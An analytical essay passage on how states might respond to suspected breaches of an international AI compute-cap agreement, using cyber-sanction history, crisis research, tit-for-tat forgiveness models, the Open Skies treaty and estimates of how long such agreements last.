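The United States often responds to cyberattacks with sanctions and indictments, which are closer than an air strike to what A might do after a breach. *Back to Reality (2018)* studies American efforts to halt Russian and Chinese cyber operations and argues for more attention to responses outside cyberspace. The best-known responses to Russia and China had rather different results.

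In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing American companies' secrets. In 2015 it also prepared sanctions, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. That September, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of commercial secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye later reported a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, and a reorganisation of the Chinese military may have contributed. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

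In December 2016 the United States expelled 35 Russian diplomats and sanctioned Russian intelligence services over interference in the presidential election. Putin did not expel any Americans at first, apparently because he hoped for better relations under Trump. In July 2017, as Congress tightened sanctions, he said the United States would have to cut 755 staff from its missions in Russia. Russian hacking also continued.

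Neither dispute became violent, and Russia's main open retaliation was also diplomatic. The United States was less successful at stopping the original behaviour, getting at best a temporary improvement from China and hardly any from Russia. China may have been easier to influence because it wanted a successful summit and could give up some commercial spying without losing much.

### When the first act kills nobody

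People are much more willing to support military retaliation when an attack causes deaths. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found far more support for air strikes after cyberattacks that caused American casualties than after those that did only economic harm. An oversized training run kills nobody and may do no economic harm for months, so the public would probably favour a mild reply.

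The SolarWinds hack, which came to light in December 2020, is a closer comparison. Hackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence had secretly entered American government networks months earlier, and the breach killed nobody. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* describes a survey in which half of women favoured sanctions, 27% a cyberattack and 13% a physical response. Only about half of the respondents had seen much news about the hack, and a breach of a compute cap would be even harder to explain on television.

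But A's leaders might react to what B's model could do next year, as Kennedy reacted to missiles that had not been fired. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on how such stakes matter. They studied the first three moves (the triggering act, the response and the counter-response) in 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. They recorded whether each move was violent and tested 18 hypotheses about what made restraint or violence more likely.

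States were more likely to answer a non-violent challenge without violence if the challenger had a large military budget or many allies. This is mildly encouraging, because the United States and China both have large military budgets. States were also more likely to respond without violence if they had a strong human rights record at home, or an ally with many other allies to protect, since such an ally has good reason to discourage recklessness.

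Beardsley and colleagues found that states were less likely to copy each other when the stakes were high, which they had not predicted. If a state acted without violence while facing a threat of grave damage or a threat to its existence, its opponent was less likely to respond without violence. Violent acts were also less likely to bring a violent reply. When the stakes were low, states tended to copy each other. In 36 crises, all three moves were violent although neither side felt gravely threatened, and many of these were border clashes that both sides probably expected to contain.

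Beardsley and colleagues call this finding speculative, and confirmed only five of their 18 hypotheses. Their data also leave out disputes in which nobody thought fighting had become more likely, so a breach that A answered with a tariff might not count as a crisis. If the pattern holds for AI, a small breach might lead to an exchange of similar penalties that stays within limits. But if A saw the breach as a threat to its survival, it could not rely on its own restraint to keep B restrained.

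## Which replies can be undone

Limited penalties do little lasting harm if both states go back under the cap afterwards. But the states may fail to do so even if both would prefer it, and a single mistaken accusation can be enough to stop them.

### How a false alarm becomes a feud

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat: each does this year what it saw the other do last year. Both comply until A's analysts mistake ordinary work in one of B's data centres for a forbidden training run. The next year, A trains an oversized model in reply, while B still complies. The year after that, B responds to A's run with its own, but A has seen B comply and has gone back under the cap. A then has a real breach to answer, and the two states take turns exceeding the cap indefinitely.

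*Path of intuitive compassion to transform conflicts into enduring peace and prosperity* calls this pattern a "death spiral". In Gan's payoffs, a state gets 3.2 when it advances alone and 0.6 when it holds back alone, so each would average 1.9 a year instead of the 2.5 it had under the agreement. (Gan's game has no return to the pause, so using its payoffs year after year stretches it.)

A second false alarm makes things worse. If A wrongly thinks that B has breached again in a year when A was due to comply, both states race and each gets 1.0. If a state happened to miss a breach, the feud would end. When false alarms and missed breaches are equally likely, the two states spend a quarter of their years in mutual restraint over the long run. This fraction stays the same however rare the mistakes are, because rarer mistakes lengthen the bad periods as well as the good ones.

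### How often to forgive

Per Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, calculated how forgiving a player can safely be. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992), in *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations*, then simulated evolution among 100 competing strategies. Tit-for-tat displaced the strategies that nearly always defected, and then a more forgiving version, generous tit-for-tat, displaced it. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it still cooperates with probability q after an apparent defection. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, analyzed a simplified version of the contest mathematically and showed that its possible outcomes depend on q.

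Let T be the payoff from advancing alone (3.2), R the payoff from mutual restraint (2.5), P the payoff from a race (1.0) and S the payoff from holding back alone (0.6). The standard formula for the most that a player can safely forgive is

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The formula limits how often A can forgive breaches, so that B doesn't gain from breaching in either of two ways. B might breach once and then return to the cap, gaining 0.7 in the first year and losing 1.9 in the next if A answered. To deter this, A has to answer at least 0.7/1.9 of such breaches, or 37%, and can forgive 63%. B might instead breach every year, getting 3.2 when A forgave it and 1.0 when A raced too. B's average stays below 2.5 as long as A forgives no more than 1.5/2.2 of the breaches, or 68%. A has to prevent both, so it can forgive only about 63%.

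At that rate, most false alarms don't start a feud. A false alarm leads A to train an oversized model 37% of the time, B answers in 14% of cases, and A replies to B's answer in 5%.

No government would decide at random whether to retaliate for a suspected breach. If the harm grows in proportion to the size of a run, A could get the same effect by answering every apparent breach at 37% of its size. An excess of 100 units would bring a reply of 37, then perhaps 14, then 5. *Evolutionary games on graphs* lists a more familiar remedy, which is to retaliate only after two defections in a row. But B could exploit this by breaching every other year, and would average 2.85.

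A could also punish once and then offer to cooperate whatever B does. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated players who took turns and sometimes made mistakes, and found that a strategy like this was the main one in the group that sustained cooperation. The strategy closely resembles a matched step followed by a return to the cap. The simulations could also settle into constant defection or into Grim, a strategy that never resumes cooperation after a defection and so resembles a permanent restart.

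Forgiveness matters less if B really did exceed the cap by accident, because B knows it was at fault and can accept A's reply without retaliating. After a false accusation, B sees A's reply as the first breach, and only A can put that right.

### When A cannot afford to forgive

The 63% includes the breaches that A never notices. If A discovers half of B's breaches, it can forgive only about 26% of those. If it discovers fewer than 37%, it can't forgive any. A 32% chance of discovery was enough under the threat of a permanent restart, but here it would be too low for A to forgive any breaches. Better inspections therefore let A forgive a larger share of the breaches it discovers.

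The formula also holds only if there are many rounds and B values next year about as much as this one. If B gave next year half the weight of this year, A could again forgive only 26%. The simulations behind this research often have far more rounds than any treaty would. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) tested games with a 0.1% chance of ending after each round, or about 1,000 rounds on average. Two governments that reviewed their agreement every year might get 10 or 20 rounds.

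Mistakes also have to be rare. In the same simulations, players lost some of the benefits of cooperation in certain games once the minimum error rate reached about 1%. Monitors judging whether a data centre's workload is forbidden research might well be wrong more often than that.

The formula treats a forgiven breach as a single bad year, in which A gets 0.6, followed by another chance to respond. The calculation would be useless if a single oversized model could give B lasting control, because A would have no later year in which to correct the mistake of forgiving the breach. A would then have to learn more before deciding how to respond. The five-day deadline for explanations in MIRI's draft is useful here, because an inspection can clear up a false alarm, while a policy of forgiveness would only limit the harm it causes.

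Cross-domain replies could increase the need for forgiveness. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, modelled people who play several repeated games at once and let bad treatment in one affect their behaviour in another. Cooperation became harder to maintain and required more forgiveness. The model concerns games with different partners, but A and B could have similar trouble if a quarrel over steel made each of them quicker to see breaches of the cap. They could not simply forgive more, because A can overlook only so much without weakening deterrence.

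### What each reply leaves behind

Even if both states want to return to the cap, a reply may have changed something they can't change back.

| A's reply | What A can reverse | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A larger training run | Its permission to exceed the cap | The model and what the engineers learned |
| A chip embargo | The ban | The factories B built to replace the chips |
| Tariffs | The tariffs, if the law allows | Domestic producers who want to keep them |
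| Suspended inspections | The inspectors' access | Months with no reliable record |
| Withheld chip codes | The block on the chips | Lost working time |
| Destroyed data centres | Nothing | Perhaps two years of rebuilding |

Governments can lower a raised cap in a day, but engineers will still know how they trained a model. That advantage may fade. At the lowest published estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, developers who kept to the cap would need about two years to match a model trained with ten times the permitted compute. Limits on research do the most to preserve the agreement, but they would also prolong the violator's lead by slowing that progress.

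Restarting is harder for A to reverse than a single run, because restarting also involves building hardware. Forethought argues that states which begin by limiting hardware can easily add more later, whereas people would be very reluctant to destroy data centres and factories they had already built. So if A has to exceed a limit, it should use existing chips for one run before it orders new ones.

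Tariffs can last because somebody gains from them. In 1963 the United States announced tariffs on European brandy, starch, dextrin and light trucks because the European Economic Community had raised its charges on American chicken. It eventually dropped the other tariffs, but the 25% truck tariff was still protecting American manufacturers more than half a century later.

Legislation can keep a penalty in place even without such supporters. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. President Clinton found Russia in full compliance in 1994, but Congress did not lift the restriction on Russia until December 2012, in an act that also imposed new sanctions over human rights. A rival that knew this history would have reason to doubt an American promise to lift sanctions once it complied.

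Unlike tariffs, export bans mostly hurt domestic companies, which then press the government to lift them, as Nvidia did over chip controls. A ban may therefore be easier to end than a tariff, but it may also end before B has complied. If A wants a penalty it can reverse, it should prefer one that its president can lift without a vote and that no domestic industry wants to keep.

A gap in monitoring may be impossible to fill later, which is easy to overlook because the inspectors themselves can return the next day. In February 2021 Iran let some of the IAEA's cameras keep recording but refused to hand over the footage until sanctions ended. It removed 27 cameras in June 2022, and the agency later said it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and could not restore that knowledge. With AI, a gap of a few weeks could hide a forbidden training run.

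A gap in the record can also give people a reason to oppose the limit itself. Russia and the United States withheld data under New START while promising to respect its ceilings. Weaver (2026), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, opposed extending those ceilings partly because Washington could no longer verify that Moscow was keeping to them. His other main reason was that the United States probably now faced two nuclear peers.

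### Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies shows how a careful, reversible reply can fail. From 2002 it let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military sites. A member could restrict flights over its territory only for weather or safety reasons. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km. It said a Polish flight had endangered civil aircraft, but other members considered the limit a violation, as Davis recounts in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

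In 2017 the United States responded to Russian violations of the Open Skies Treaty by limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and stopping Russian crews from staying overnight at two air bases. The response was narrow and clearly related to the violations. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told senators that the best outcome would be Russia's return to compliance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. An American official quoted in NTD's *US prepares counter measures to Russian Open Skies Treaty violations* promised to reverse the measures "at any time" if Russia complied.

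Russia instead reduced the number of airfields that American flights could use from 1 January 2018 (The Moscow Times, 2017). Both countries were now responding to each other's restrictions with their own, and each got less from the treaty than before.

A similar exchange between Russia and Georgia did wider damage. Since 2010 Russia had banned flights near its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it recognises as independent. Georgia responded in 2012 by banning Russian flights over its territory. In 2018 the dispute prevented the members from agreeing on how to share out flights, so no regular flights took place that year. Russia offered to lift its ban if Georgia accepted Russian flights, but the two countries had not resolved the dispute by the end of 2020.

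In February 2020 Russia let American, Estonian and Lithuanian observers fly 505 km over Kaliningrad, slightly more than the limit it had set. Davis suggests Moscow may have wanted to influence the American debate over leaving the treaty. If so, the gesture came too late. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw, offered to reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance, and left in November.

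The American restrictions probably did not cause the withdrawal. The same administration had already left the Iran deal and a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, and American satellites could replace much of what the flights provided. No other member thought Russia's violations were serious enough to endanger the treaty. The restrictions kept the dispute within one subject, but in three years they produced at most a 5 km concession.

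Leaving was also far easier than returning. The president only had to give six months' notice, and he ignored conditions that Congress had set for withdrawal. Rejoining would have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. As a candidate, Joe Biden condemned the withdrawal, but his administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, and Russia left that December. An AI agreement that allowed a party to suspend its duties would avoid this problem, because the party could resume them without ratifying the agreement again.

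### Suspending duties in the right order

A and B could agree in advance on the order in which a wronged state may suspend its duties. Under MIRI's thresholds, A might first stop seeking approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, while inspectors still recorded them. This would be a reply in kind that kept A below the main cap. If B continued, A might reduce chip deliveries and then train one model as large as B's. A would suspend inspections only if everything else had failed.

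When A retaliates for a breach by B, both still need inspections. B has to see that A has stopped where it said it would, and A has to see that B has gone back under the cap. But inspections also let B keep learning about A's programme after breaking its own promise, and governments may be tempted to suspend monitoring first, as Russia did under New START.

Expiry dates can keep a reply from lasting out of habit. If chip deliveries resume after six months unless A renews the cut, A has to make a new decision to continue the penalty. But a reply with an expiry date can still last for years. The EU's main economic sanctions on Russia lapse every six months unless all its members renew them, and the members renewed them every time from 2015 to the end of 2025.

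Finke warns that developers who expect an AI agreement to lapse could prepare in advance to speed up development. Similarly, B could continue its forbidden work until a temporary penalty ended and deliveries resumed. An expiry date therefore suits the fixed penalty for the original breach, but not an embargo meant to make B stop.

A path back also needs conditions that both states can check. The earlier treaties in Finke's survey mainly cover how a member can leave, and none sets specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Finke points out that the easiest conditions to verify are often poor measures of the underlying risk. Inspectors can confirm that B's chips have done no forbidden work for 60 days, but they can hardly confirm that B has gained no lasting advantage. The agreement could restore chip deliveries after the 60 days and address any lasting advantage separately, for instance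 by requiring B to keep its model in a monitored facility.

The other state must be able to meet each condition within the agreement. The American measures under New START were easy to reverse, but Russia wanted a change in Western policy on Ukraine. Iran called its extra enrichment reversible, but it and the United States disagreed about who should move first. A and B could avoid that disagreement by setting a timetable in advance, under which B halts its run on the first day and A restores a third of the chip deliveries after each successful inspection.

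### How long an agreement might last

The AI Futures Project estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. Its main reason is that earlier arms agreements did not last. The START treaties fell apart after about thirty years, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Astral Codex Ten adds the Iran deal, which lasted barely two years before the United States left. Governments and public opinion also change, so every year brings some risk that a party will lose interest in the slowdown.

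If the risk is the same every year, a 50% risk over ten years is about 6.7% a year. A halt that had to last thirty years, as MIRI's might, would then have a one in eight chance of surviving intact. Thomas Larsen, one of Plan A's designers, told Axios that development under the plan might take "maybe a decade or so", and the plan would have about a 50% chance of surviving intact for that long.

Past agreements have done a little better than the estimate implies. The United States stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for nearly 30 years, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles for 31 and Open Skies for almost 19, and New START operated for 12 before Russia suspended it. The Iran deal was the exception. But the estimate also covers serious deterioration, and Russia was restricting Open Skies flights within eight years. Nuclear weapons also changed fairly slowly during those decades,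 whereas the temptation to break an AI limit could grow every year. About 50% therefore seems reasonable, though it is a judgement, since there are too few cases to calculate it.

Expecting a breakdown can help cause one, because it gives each state a reason to prepare for a race. It also weakens deterrence. In the earlier example of linked trade and AI agreements, a yearly risk of about 7% was enough to make both agreements fail.

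One of Plan A's designers estimates the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal at about 20%, well below the risk that the deal declines. The two risks are connected, because discovering a secret project could end the agreement. Still, if these estimates are roughly right, A should take at least as much care to avoid wrecking the agreement over weak evidence as to avoid leaving a breach unanswered.
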